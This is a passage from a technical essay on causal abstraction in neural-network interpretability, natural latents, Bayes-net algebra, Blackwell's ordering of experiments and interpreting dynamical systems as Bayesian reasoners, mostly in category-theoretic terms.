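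As in the example with m + n and m − n, no do-intervention can make this swap, because the new u and v depend on the base's value of c. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow interventions that edit a mechanism instead of replacing it. They keep only families of edits that behave like ordinary interventions: as with setting individual digits of a number, edits to different variables give the same result in either order, and a later edit to a variable overrides an earlier one. They prove that every reversible change of variables produces such a family, and that the model in the new variables is an exact transformation of the old one.

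In practice, researchers find φ using distributed alignment search. They choose how many dimensions to assign to each of the algorithm's variables, and restrict φ to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the space of activations. They then train the matrix, but not the network, until swaps produce the algorithm's answers. In a network trained on the shape task, this method recovers the two-comparison algorithm, which is not apparent from inspecting the weights.

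Lorenz and Tull consider earlier treatments of distributed abstraction implicit and define it formally. In a string diagram, the swap is drawn as a box for φ, with one of its output wires cut and replaced by a new input, followed by a box for the inverse of φ. The swap is another query, so the consistency equation for constructive abstraction applies unchanged. The categorical version does not add a way to find φ.

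### Three concepts in two dimensions

Englberger and Dhami relax the definition of a functor to describe superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. With an ordinary functor between Markov categories, the joint values of A and B are pairs of a value of A and a value of B. If the concepts are perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, these pairs can be converted to joint values and back, and the functor is called strong. A lax functor requires only the conversion from pairs to joint values.

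For example, let three concepts be directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The conversion sends strengths (p, q, r) to the point pv₁ + qv₂ + rv₃. It sends both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) to the origin, so it isn't reversible in general. But if only one concept is present, we can recover the strengths by measuring the point's component along each direction and replacing negative results with 0. This turns v₂ back into (0, 1, 0), but turns v₁ + v₂ into (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0).

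Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set, and they rely on concepts rarely occurring together. Englberger and Dhami describe training one as a search for a natural transformation from a lax functor, the network, to an ordinary functor in which every concept has its own variable. This restates the problem without solving it, because the definition of a lax functor allows any one-way conversion. Whether the autoencoder recovers the concepts depends on how often they occur together, which the definition leaves out.

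Three concepts fit badly into two dimensions only because the conversion is linear. Without that restriction, one could pack three real numbers into two by interleaving their decimal digits. That would be a strange account of how a network works, but the general definition of distributed abstraction allows any reversible change of variables.

### A match for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes distributed abstraction uninformative. They consider interchange interventions, including those that copy values from runs that already contain swaps. For these, any algorithm is a distributed abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

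- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs never produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to arrange the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are random real numbers. They acknowledge that the third can fail, but think it usually holds in practice. The last assumption requires the network and the algorithm to already agree on every input, so the theorem concerns only how the network reaches its answers. This makes the theorem narrower than the paper's slogan that any network maps to any algorithm.

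The proof builds φ in two stages. The first gives new coordinates to the states that actual runs produce, so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state. A single real number can do this because there are only countably many such states. Any coordinate we assign to a + b then encodes a + b, along with everything else about the input.

Swapping coordinates creates combinations that no ordinary run produces. For each one, Sutter and colleagues find the algorithm's answer and choose φ so that its inverse maps the combination to an unused state that leads to that answer. In the adding example, the inverse maps the swap between (4, 5, 7) and (1, 2, 3) to a state that leads to 12. For the algorithm that starts with b + c, the inverse of a different φ maps the swap to a state that leads to 13. The change of variables does the addition, and the network only outputs the result.

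### What happens in real networks

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from data, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They compared individual neurons, orthogonal matrices and reversible neural networks, which can apply complicated nonlinear transformations to the activations and undo them exactly.

The first experiment used a version of the shape task with lists of numbers. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. When the maps were orthogonal matrices, the match with the two-comparison algorithm was much worse in the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are easier to find earlier in the network. When the maps were reversible networks, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this evidence about location disappeared. The most complex maps scored over 80% even in networks with random weights.

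An algorithm that only copies the first item did not match. It stayed near 50%, about the level of guessing, with all three kinds of map. The reversible network could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm almost perfectly, but not the full set of 1.28 million, so Sutter and colleagues think the network was too small to learn the map their theorem describes.

A more revealing test used networks trained to follow a known algorithm. Two algorithms can compute "P and Q, or Q and R". The first works out "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately, and the second works out Q and "P or R". In a network trained to use the first, orthogonal matrices matched that algorithm almost perfectly in the relevant layer and scored about 75% for the second. In a network trained to use the second, the first scored about 65%. When reversible networks replaced the orthogonal matrices, the two algorithms scored almost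 the same in both cases.

The language experiments used Pythia, a family of openly available models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduces two people and says that one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet non-linear maps trained on a million swaps reached 100% on models of every size with random weights. The largest model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training. The score of the linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

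Sutter and colleagues no longer found a match in the untrained 410-million-parameter model when they tested it with names that hadn't been used to train the map. In the trained model, the non-linear map still gave a perfect match, and the linear one still did fairly well.

### Whether the categorical conditions help

The definition of constructive abstraction does exclude the untrained language models. It requires the network to match the algorithm on every set of interventions, including the empty set, so the network must give the right answers when nobody intervenes, which the untrained models don't. They can still score 100% on swaps because, after a swap, the inverse of φ can send the result to a state that leads to the right name. When nothing changes, φ and its inverse cancel out, which leaves the model's usual wrong answer. Reports of interchange intervention accuracy should therefore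 include the network's ordinary accuracy.

A network that solves the task is harder to rule out. The general categorical conditions require the abstraction map to be deterministic, reach every coarse value and satisfy the consistency equation. For an algorithm with one intermediate step, we can meet all of them with an artificial φ. We group the network's states by the answer they lead to, and the new coordinates by the answer the algorithm assigns them. We map the states from actual runs to the coordinates the algorithm requires, then pair up the remaining states and coordinates within each answer, which is possible because both sets are infinite and equally large. The equation then holds for every value of the intermediate variable, including values that no input produces. Leaving a query's inputs open fixed a loophole in older definitions, but it doesn't prevent this construction.

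Other requirements in the categorical literature don't help much either. The standard category for continuous probability requires only that the pairing be measurable, a condition it can meet. Mechanism-level abstraction also compares the wiring, but densely connected networks tend to fail its test even when they follow the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues disturb the variables that a summary leaves out, which makes a false match harder to learn, but the same pairing can be arranged to hold under any disturbance.

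### Limiting the change of variables

The remaining option is to restrict φ itself. Sutter and colleagues say that the problem doesn't arise for linear maps, and suggest using them when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant concepts linearly. But some concepts may not be stored that way, so a linear map's failure to find a concept doesn't show that the concept is absent. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may do part of the task themselves.

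Researchers already disagreed about linear swaps. As Sutter and colleagues recount, Makelov and co-authors argued in 2024 that a swap can change the answer by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the concept it seems to control. Wu and co-authors replied that such illusions may come from how people evaluate the swaps, and that the illusions depend on the definition of causation. Jørgensen and co-authors also made the point about definitions in 2025.

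Another possible restriction is to test the map on new inputs, and the experiment with new names supports this. Such a test can reveal that a map has memorised its training examples, but it may not identify the right algorithm. In the experiments with known algorithms, the non-linear maps still matched the wrong algorithm when tested on freshly drawn lists of numbers.

The remaining proposals limit or measure the map's complexity. They come from an older debate about probes, small models that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. A powerful probe can itself learn the concept instead of finding it in the network. Researchers responded by testing how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the information needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues think the debate never settled how to balance accuracy against complexity,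 and they don't settle it for causal abstraction.

Category theory offers one way to test a proposed limit, which is to check whether composition preserves it. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so two linear abstractions applied in sequence still obey the linear restriction. Two reversible networks with ten layers each, however, can require twenty layers when composed. Limits on complexity therefore have to add up across steps, as the errors of approximate abstractions do.

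## Concepts that different agents share

Two agents can make exactly the same testable predictions while using very different internal variables, just as two algorithms can add the same three numbers in different orders. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. In practice, though, different agents' concepts seem to match often. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of likely meanings, and researchers find concepts that people recognise inside neural networks. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee that one agent's variables can be translated into another's.

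Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two distant parts of a gas. Each also uses a latent variable, an unobserved variable that helps explain the observations. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, without knowing which latent Bob uses.

### Mediation and redundancy

A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

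- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

For example, suppose a shop prints the date and a randomly chosen joke on every receipt, and X₁ and X₂ are two receipts from the same day. The date is a natural latent, because each receipt shows it and the jokes are unrelated. The date and the first receipt's joke together also make the receipts independent, but this variable is not redundant, because the first joke can't be determined from the second receipt.

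Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. Anything that both observations reveal must be part of whatever connects them. The exact case has a short proof:

1. Fix a value λ of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, since both are Λ′.
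3. Given λ, drawing Λ′ twice therefore gives the same result as drawing it once and copying it. This is the test for determinism in a Markov category, so λ leaves only one possible value for Λ′.

If Alice's latent is natural, every mediator that Bob could use as his latent determines it. Conversely, if Alice's latent is a mediator and every mediator determines it, then it is natural. This is because X₁ is itself a mediator: once X₁ is known, it is constant and therefore independent of X₂. X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. Any two natural latents determine each other, since both are mediators.

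Information theorists studied the two conditions separately in the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner studied the largest variable that each of two observations determines, and Aaron Wyner studied the least information that makes two observations independent. Natural latents are the case in which the two coincide. Exact natural latents are rare. If every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, then any variable that each of them determines, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), must be constant.

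The guarantee also requires that both agents already divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, and that Bob's latent explains all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. If Bob only memorises a table of joint probabilities, he may have no latent for Alice's concept to translate into.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has similar aims. *Condensation*, a 2025 introduction by Abram Demski, presents both theories as attempts to explain how to posit latent variables. According to *A Summary of Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat's theory provides measures for selecting models whose concepts are more objective, and conditions under which two agents will use the same concepts. That post was written to compare the two theories mathematically, which nobody had yet done.

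### Errors, and a coin of unknown bias

Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits. The entropy H(Y | X) is the average number of bits needed to specify Y for someone who knows X. It is 0 if X determines Y. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that X and Y reveal about each other on average. The mediation error ε_med is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that the observations still share once we know Λ. The redundancy errors are ε₁ = H(Λ′ | X₁) and ε₂ = H(Λ′ | X₂). The theorem then becomes

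H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) proves the bound using Bayes nets. The proof starts with the diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂, which represents the mediation condition and has error ε_med. It then attaches one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂. The first copy adds at most ε₁ to the error, and would add none if X₁ determined Λ′ exactly. The second adds at most ε₂. Discarding X₁ and X₂ cannot increase the error, and leaves the diagram Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′. This diagram expresses the condition that Λ determines Λ′, and its error is H(Λ′ | Λ).

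In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias Λ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so ε_med = 0. Let Λ′ be the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly. The second batch usually has the same median, but leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′ on average. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from 1,000 flips, so Λ′ is in serious doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit.

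Wentworth and Lorell use the larger redundancy error for both batches and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. They leave the tighter bound of 0.058 bits as an exercise. That bound follows directly from using each batch's own error, because ε₁ = 0.

### When the latent itself is uncertain

The bias is harder to treat as a natural latent than the median is to treat as a redundant variable, because no finite number of flips determines a real number exactly. The bias can be rounded, but coarse rounding leaves the batches dependent even given the rounded value, and fine rounding makes the rounded value hard to recover from one batch.

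The theory's first version, *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), instead used a weaker redundancy condition. Each observation only has to provide nearly all the information about Λ that both provide together, so the errors are I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁). A latent that meets the weaker condition is called stochastic, and one that each observation nearly determines is called deterministic. We can compute the errors for the coin:

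| Flips in each batch | Bits that the batches share | Bits that a second batch adds about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | about 3.9 | about 0.5 |

With single flips, the error is larger than the information the latent is supposed to explain, which is why the 2023 post says that two single flips don't have a good natural latent. With 1,000 flips, the error is larger in bits than with single flips, but small compared with the shared information. The error doesn't shrink as the batches grow, because doubling a large amount of data always adds about half a bit of information about the bias. But the shared information keeps growing, so the bias explains a growing fraction of it.

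The exact number of heads in both batches together is a sufficient statistic for the bias and gives an excellent estimate of it, but it is not a natural latent. Anyone who knows the total and one batch can work out how many heads were in the other, so the batches are strongly dependent given the total. A natural latent has to leave some uncertainty about the last few digits of the total.

The deterministic version gives cleaner guarantees because a stochastic latent can include irrelevant noise, such as an unrelated coin flip that need not be recoverable from Bob's latent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to show that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a good deterministic one does too. They announced a proof in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error in it. The translation theorem does not depend on that proof.

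Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, proved the result a year later with the help of language models and the proof assistant Lean. For any two variables X and Y with finitely many values, and any stochastic latent V, some function Γ of the data satisfies

I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C × [I(X; Y | V) + I(V; X | Y) + I(V; Y | X)].

Lorell's constant C was 1,771. Contributors to the discussion lowered it to 698 and then to 96, and one showed that it can't be less than 1.948.

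The size of the constant matters because two trivial latents always exist. Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that a constant latent has total error I(X; Y), and a latent that copies one of the variables has total error H(X | Y) or H(Y | X). For Carol's coin, the constant latent, which amounts to using no concept, has an error of about 3.9 bits. The bias has a stochastic error of about 0.5 bits for each batch, or 1 bit in total, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, which is weaker than the 3.9 bits the constant latent already achieves. With C close to 2, the guarantee would be about 2 bits, which would be informative. Numerical tests by Gillen and Harwood suggest that the true constant is close to 2.

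The theorem adds the three errors together because no constant in the bound would work if the mediation error were not allowed to increase at all. A comment by the AI model Claude Opus 5 showed this with an example. Suppose X is a fair coin flip, Y is a noisy copy of it, and V reveals X one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. V has a slightly smaller mediation error than a constant latent and almost no redundancy error. A deterministic latent cannot reveal X only occasionally, so it must either be constant, which makes the mediation error slightly larger, or always reveal something, which brings the full redundancy error.

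### Diagrams that imply other diagrams

The drawing proof is part of a larger system, which Wentworth and Lorell set out in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (2023). Unlike a causal model, this system starts with a distribution and uses a graph only to assert how that distribution factors into a product, so one distribution can satisfy many graphs. The distribution in the rain example satisfies both rain → sensor → alarm and rain ← sensor ← alarm, because each graph requires only that rain and the alarm be independent given the sensor. If the second graph were read as a causal model, it would give wrong predictions about interventions.

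The rules derive new graphs from old ones. The post does not use category theory, but we can ask which rules would hold in Markov categories if the graphs were exact:

| Rule | What it allows | Where the exact version holds |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rooting | Redirect the arrows of a chain so that they all point away from a chosen variable | Wherever conditionals exist, since boxes have to be reversed |
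| Joint independence | Conclude that variables are all independent if each is independent of the rest taken together | Every Markov category |
| Frankenstein | Take each variable's incoming arrows from either of two graphs | Every Markov category |
| Factorization transfer | Apply one distribution's graph to another distribution close to it | Trivial, since the two distributions are equal |
| Stitching | Join models of two systems that interact only through shared variables | Unclear, since the usual proof divides by a probability |
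| Bookkeeping | Add arrows, or read independences from a graph | Every Markov category for adding arrows; d-separation uses conditionals |

Bookkeeping originally included an incorrect rule that allowed people to reorder any group of variables in which every pair is joined by an arrow. In rain → sensor → alarm, the sensor and the alarm form such a group, and reversing the arrow between them gives rain → sensor ← alarm. In this graph, rain is independent of the alarm, which is false. The rule is safe if no arrows enter the group from outside. Wentworth corrected the post after a reader helped find the mistake.

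### The question about Markov categories

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, reviewed the post and asked whether there was "a category-theoretic story behind the rules". Another commenter replied that a Bayes net is just a functor. Kosoy agreed but wanted a proof that certain equations between string diagrams imply the others in any Markov category. Some rules might hold for ordinary probability but fail in other Markov categories.

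A researcher writing as Lorxus had spent a summer on this problem and gave a partial answer. Lorxus had derived the joint independence rule from the ordinary rules for redrawing, and thought string diagrams need no special rule for factorization transfer because it is so natural in them. The Frankenstein and stitching rules seemed harder because they combine two diagrams and involve arbitrary choices, and Lorxus expected to have to assume the Frankenstein rule. Lorxus later mentioned drafts covering all the rules, a couple of which had turned out to have subtleties. Lorxus had not yet finished rewriting the proofs about natural latents or published the work.

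The exact Frankenstein rule does not need to be an assumption, however. Suppose that a distribution satisfies two graphs, and that we can number the variables so that no arrow in either graph points from a later variable to an earlier one. Then we can derive the rule as follows:

1. Draw the first graph as a string diagram with one box for each variable, and discard every variable after X_k. The last box now has no used output, so we can erase it, then the one before it, and so on down to X_k.
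2. What remains is a box for X_k attached to a diagram for the earlier variables.
3. Do the same with the second graph. This gives another box for X_k, perhaps with different inputs, attached to another diagram for the earlier variables.
4. The two diagrams for the earlier variables represent the same distribution, so either one can replace the other. Both boxes for X_k therefore work on top of either diagram.
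5. Build the distribution from X₁ upwards, choosing the box for each variable from either graph.

For example, suppose each of three dice is independent of the other two taken together. The graph for the second die's independence has no arrow into the second die, and the graph for the third die's independence has no arrow into the third die. No arrow can point to the first die because it comes first. Choosing these boxes therefore gives a diagram with no arrows, which means that the three dice are jointly independent.

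Like the proof of contraction, the derivation uses only discarding and the replacement of equal diagrams, so it also holds for possibilities. The exact theorem about natural latents does too, if we express redundancy as an equation: computing Λ′ from X₁ and again from X₂ gives the same joint result with Λ as computing it once and copying it.

Kosoy also asked for a full classification of the rules, but no finite list can be complete for ordinary probability. Cheuk Ting Li proved in 2022 that no algorithm can decide, in general, which conditional independences follow from others. A Bayes net can express any single conditional independence, so Li's result also applies to the algebra.

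### Equations that are almost true

The harder part of Kosoy's question concerns the errors. Redrawing replaces a diagram with an equal one, but Wentworth and Lorell mostly need diagrams that are only nearly correct. They measure the error of a graph by the KL divergence from the actual distribution to the product that the graph describes. This error splits into one term for each variable:

error = Σ_k I(X_k ; earlier variables | parents of X_k).

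Each term is the information about X_k that the graph wrongly omits. When the Frankenstein rule takes a variable's arrows from one of the graphs, it also takes that graph's term for the variable. The new error is therefore at most the sum of the two old ones.

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which is why errors failed to add in Rischel and Weichwald's example with two air conditioners. The Frankenstein rule avoids this problem by comparing every graph with the same actual distribution. The failed proof of August 2025 changed the distribution that the errors referred to, because it replaced the latent with a new one drawn at random using only one of the observations. Lorell later proved a version of this step using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which satisfies the triangle inequality. If the old latent has Jensen–Shannon divergences ε₁ and ε₂ for the two redundancy conditions,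 the new latent has no error for one condition and at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² for the other.

Paolo Perrone's work on Markov categories and entropy offers part of a bridge between exact diagrams and errors in bits. Perrone adds a divergence between processes to a Markov category and requires that the errors of a composite be at most the sum of the errors of its parts. Entropy then measures how far a process is from being deterministic. For a distribution p, we compare drawing a value once and copying it with drawing twice:

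Σ_x p(x) log₂(p(x) / p(x)²) = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ p(x).

The right side is Shannon's entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. Wentworth and Lorell's diagram Y ← X → Y represents the same comparison for Y given X, and its error is H(Y | X). The two approaches therefore use the same definition of one variable nearly determining another.

This does not yet give the approximate rules. Perrone compares channels by their worst input, whereas Wentworth and Lorell average over inputs, so a rare input with a large error matters much more in Perrone's version. More basically, Perrone's condition bounds the error of a whole diagram using the errors of its parts, while the Frankenstein rule requires dividing the error of a whole graph among its variables. KL divergence allows this division, but not every divergence does, so a categorical proof would need it as a further axiom. With a true distance instead,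 each redrawing step would add at most its own error, but the errors would no longer be entropies.

### Concepts and goals

Natural latents concern prediction, but agents with different goals may want to keep different information. The statistician David Blackwell found the standard way to compare sources of information in the early 1950s. An experiment is a channel f from the state of the world to an observation. It is at least as informative as another experiment g if some channel c satisfies

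g = c ∘ f.

If f and g are two ways of observing the world, we can sometimes simulate g by adding noise to the results of f, or discarding some of them, without looking at the world again. Blackwell proved that this is possible exactly when f is at least as useful as g for every decision, whatever the decision-maker's goal and initial beliefs.

The rain sensor and the alarm are an example, since the alarm responds only to the sensor. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has no reason to prefer the alarm. As before, the sensor changes the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.66 or 0.05, while the alarm changes it only to 0.57 or 0.13. Each pair averages to 0.3 when its values are weighted by how often they occur, but the sensor's values are further apart.

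Blackwell's definition uses only composition, so it makes sense in any Markov category. Tobias Fritz, Tomáš Gonda, Perrone and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel proved a categorical version of the theorem. Under suitable axioms, one experiment can simulate another if and only if its updated beliefs are more spread out in the appropriate sense. The axioms include a way to treat distributions as values, because the theorem compares distributions over beliefs. The result covers both the classical theorem and a version in which the added noise can depend on the prior.

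Work on the LessWrong forum has used Blackwell's ordering to study when agents with different goals would keep the same information. An agent sees a state, stores one of a limited number of messages, and later chooses an action using only the message. If one way of choosing messages is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense, it serves every goal at least as well. But memory limits usually leave many options that the ordering can't compare. For any way of dividing the states into as many groups as there are messages, a goal that rewards a different action in each group makes that division optimal. Shared concepts therefore need some restriction on the goals or the environment.

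The best concept can also change completely as memory grows. Suppose a state is a number from 0 to 5, all equally likely, and the agent can make one guess. It earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the number is even or odd, or 1.2 for correctly guessing the remainder after division by 3. With two messages, the agent should store whether the number is even, which earns 1 every time. With three, it should store the remainder, which earns 1.2 every time. The two concepts are independent, so the concept stored by the agent with more memory gives no information about the one stored by the agent with less.

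Natural latents provide one kind of agreement across goals. If Λ is an exact natural latent, X₁ determines Λ, and once Λ is known, the rest of X₁ gives no further information about X₂. X₁ and Λ are then equally informative about X₂ in Blackwell's sense, so any agent that observes only X₁ and cares only about X₂ can keep just Λ and do as well as if it had kept all of X₁. In a gas, for example, an agent that observes nearby molecules and cares only about the far side of the container can keep just the temperature, but one that cares about a particular nearby molecule has to remember more.

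## When a system can be said to have beliefs

The theory of natural latents assumes that Alice and Bob are agents, each with a probability distribution and a latent variable. A thermostat or a neural network has only internal states that change over time. Before we can ask whether such a system's concepts match ours, we need to know what would make some of those states beliefs.

One old answer comes from the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. If the claim were right, anything that reliably controlled its surroundings would have to be a model of them.

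*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Conant and Ashby count a regulator as a model of a system if its state is a function of the system's state, so that it behaves like a coarse copy of the system. They prove this only for regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Suppose a room has two identical heaters, and a controller flips a coin to choose which one to use when the room is cold. It works as well as a controller that always uses the first heater, but its choice isn't a function of the room's state, so it isn't a model in their sense.

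Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, such as vehicles whose light sensors connect straight to their motors. Virgo and colleagues therefore keep the slogan but change what "model" means. Under their definition, an observer must be able to read the regulator's states as beliefs about the system, but the regulator doesn't have to resemble the system.

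### Assigning beliefs to states

This approach began with Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They define a machine as a channel that takes the current state and an input to the next state. An interpretation of the machine adds two things:

- An interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each machine state y a probability distribution ψ(h | y) over the hidden states h of an outside world.
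- A model κ, which is a channel from the current hidden state to the next hidden state and the machine's next input.

Together they predict the next hidden state h′ and the next input s:

P(h′, s | y) = Σ_h ψ(h | y) κ(h′, s | h).

If the machine then receives s and moves to y′, the belief assigned to y′ must be the one that Bayes' rule requires:

ψ(h′ | y′) = P(h′, s | y) / P(s | y).

This is the consistency equation. Like the equations for abstraction, it requires two routes to give the same result. Letting the machine move and then reading off its belief must match reading off its belief and then updating that belief. If P(s | y) = 0, the input is impossible under the interpretation, and the equation allows any belief afterwards.

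One of the paper's examples is a counter that goes up by 1 for each plus it receives and down by 1 for each minus. We can read it as working out which of two coins produces its inputs. Coin A gives a plus 75% of the time, and coin B gives one 25% of the time. Each plus triples the odds in favour of coin A, and each minus divides them by three:

| Count | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
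| Probability of coin A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

(The paper's printed formula swaps the coins and halves the probabilities.) At a count of 1, the predicted probability of a plus is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. After a plus, Bayes' rule gives 0.5625/0.625 = 0.9, which is the belief assigned to a count of 2.

The equation has no term for the real source of the inputs. If the inputs alternate between plus and minus, the assigned beliefs still update correctly, although there are no coins. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor intend this, because a reasoner can be consistent and wrong. In this respect their theory differs from the free energy principle, which derives the model from the actual environment.

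A machine can also have many interpretations. If one coin gives a plus 60% of the time and the other 40%, the counter's beliefs are equally consistent, but a count of 2 now means a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.90. Another machine in the paper keeps separate counts of pluses and minuses. Subtracting one count from the other is an abstraction map from this machine to the first one, so the pair of counts can inherit the beliefs about the two coins. We can also read the pair as an estimate of the bias of a single coin, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and both readings fit the machine's behaviour equally well.

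Noise restricts the theory much more, because the equation has to hold for every next state that can occur, however unlikely. Suppose a machine with finitely many states has a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping into any given state after any input. From any starting state, an input that the interpretation treats as possible can lead to every state, so every state must have the same belief, namely the posterior after that input. The machine then has only trivial interpretations, in which its beliefs never change. Exact interpretations therefore suit idealised descriptions of hardware better than the hardware itself. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor expect that similar equations exist for approximate inference, but don't supply one.

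The closest older idea in statistics is the conjugate prior, a family of distributions in which Bayesian updating always produces another member of the family. A computer can then update a few parameters, such as the two counts, instead of recalculating a whole distribution. For a deterministic machine and a hidden variable that never changes, the consistency equation is the definition of a conjugate prior that Bart Jacobs had given in string diagrams. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor start from the update rule and look for a model of the data, which reverses the order statisticians follow. They also generalise the definition to hidden states that change. Using string diagrams, they prove that a deterministic machine with a consistent interpretation ends up with the correct posterior after any sequence of inputs, for continuous as well as finite variables.

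### Adding goals and actions

A machine that only updates beliefs isn't an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and goals using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In such a problem, an agent sees only part of the world's state and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The standard solution is a policy π* that gives the best action for each belief. A machine counts as solving the problem if its beliefs update consistently and its output in every state m is the best action for the belief assigned to that state:

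output(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a solution that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number from 0 to 1, which we read as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. The machine takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and the other if it is higher.

The rewards, like the hidden states, belong to the interpretation, and the machine never receives them. Its actions therefore have to be optimal only in the world that the interpretation describes. Biehl and Virgo propose to define an agent as the machine together with the decision problem. They present this as one example of a precise definition, and don't argue that all agents are rational or have beliefs and goals.

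### Models in control theory

Control theorists call their version of Conant and Ashby's slogan the internal model principle. Suppose a building needs heating at night but not during the day. If a controller keeps the temperature perfectly constant, it can't use a thermometer inside the building to decide when to switch the heating on, because the reading never changes. The controller therefore has to contain something that keeps time with day and night.

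In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) ask how this kind of model relates to the beliefs that cognitive scientists attribute to brains. For systems without inputs, a model in control theory is a map onto a simpler system that forms a commuting square. Parity is such a map for the counter that goes from 0 to 5 and starts over.

One version of the internal model principle has three assumptions. The environment evolves by itself and disturbs the plant, the part that the controller acts on. The whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there. From then on, the controller runs without using its input. It follows that the controller models the whole system, including itself.

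The classical version adds a fourth assumption, that each state of the environment then occurs with only one state of the whole system, and concludes that the controller models the environment. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. They also consider the third assumption strong, because a controller that has to correct random disturbances can never stop using its input.

Baltieri and colleagues obtain beliefs from such a model by reversing the map. Parity sends 0, 2 and 4 to "even", so the reversed map sends "even" to the set {0, 2, 4}, which can be read as the belief that the counter is at 0, 2 or 4. After one step, "even" becomes "odd" and the belief becomes {1, 3, 5}. The reversed map is a total relation, which is a process in the possibilistic Markov category, where the consistency equation makes sense without probabilities. They prove that the reversed map always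 satisfies this equation. Their proof uses the positivity axiom, as did the proof of Fritz's result on deterministic outputs.

The resulting beliefs are unusual because they never overlap and don't depend on observations. In the parity example, they don't overlap because each number has only one parity. The interpretation takes the counter's previous value as its input, but its model of the counter is imprecise, so that 2 can lead to 1, 3 or 5. Learning that the counter was at 2 then adds nothing to knowing that it was even. The counter that distinguishes two coins has neither limitation, so an interpretation map is a more general kind of model than the one in control theory.

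### The good regulator theorem

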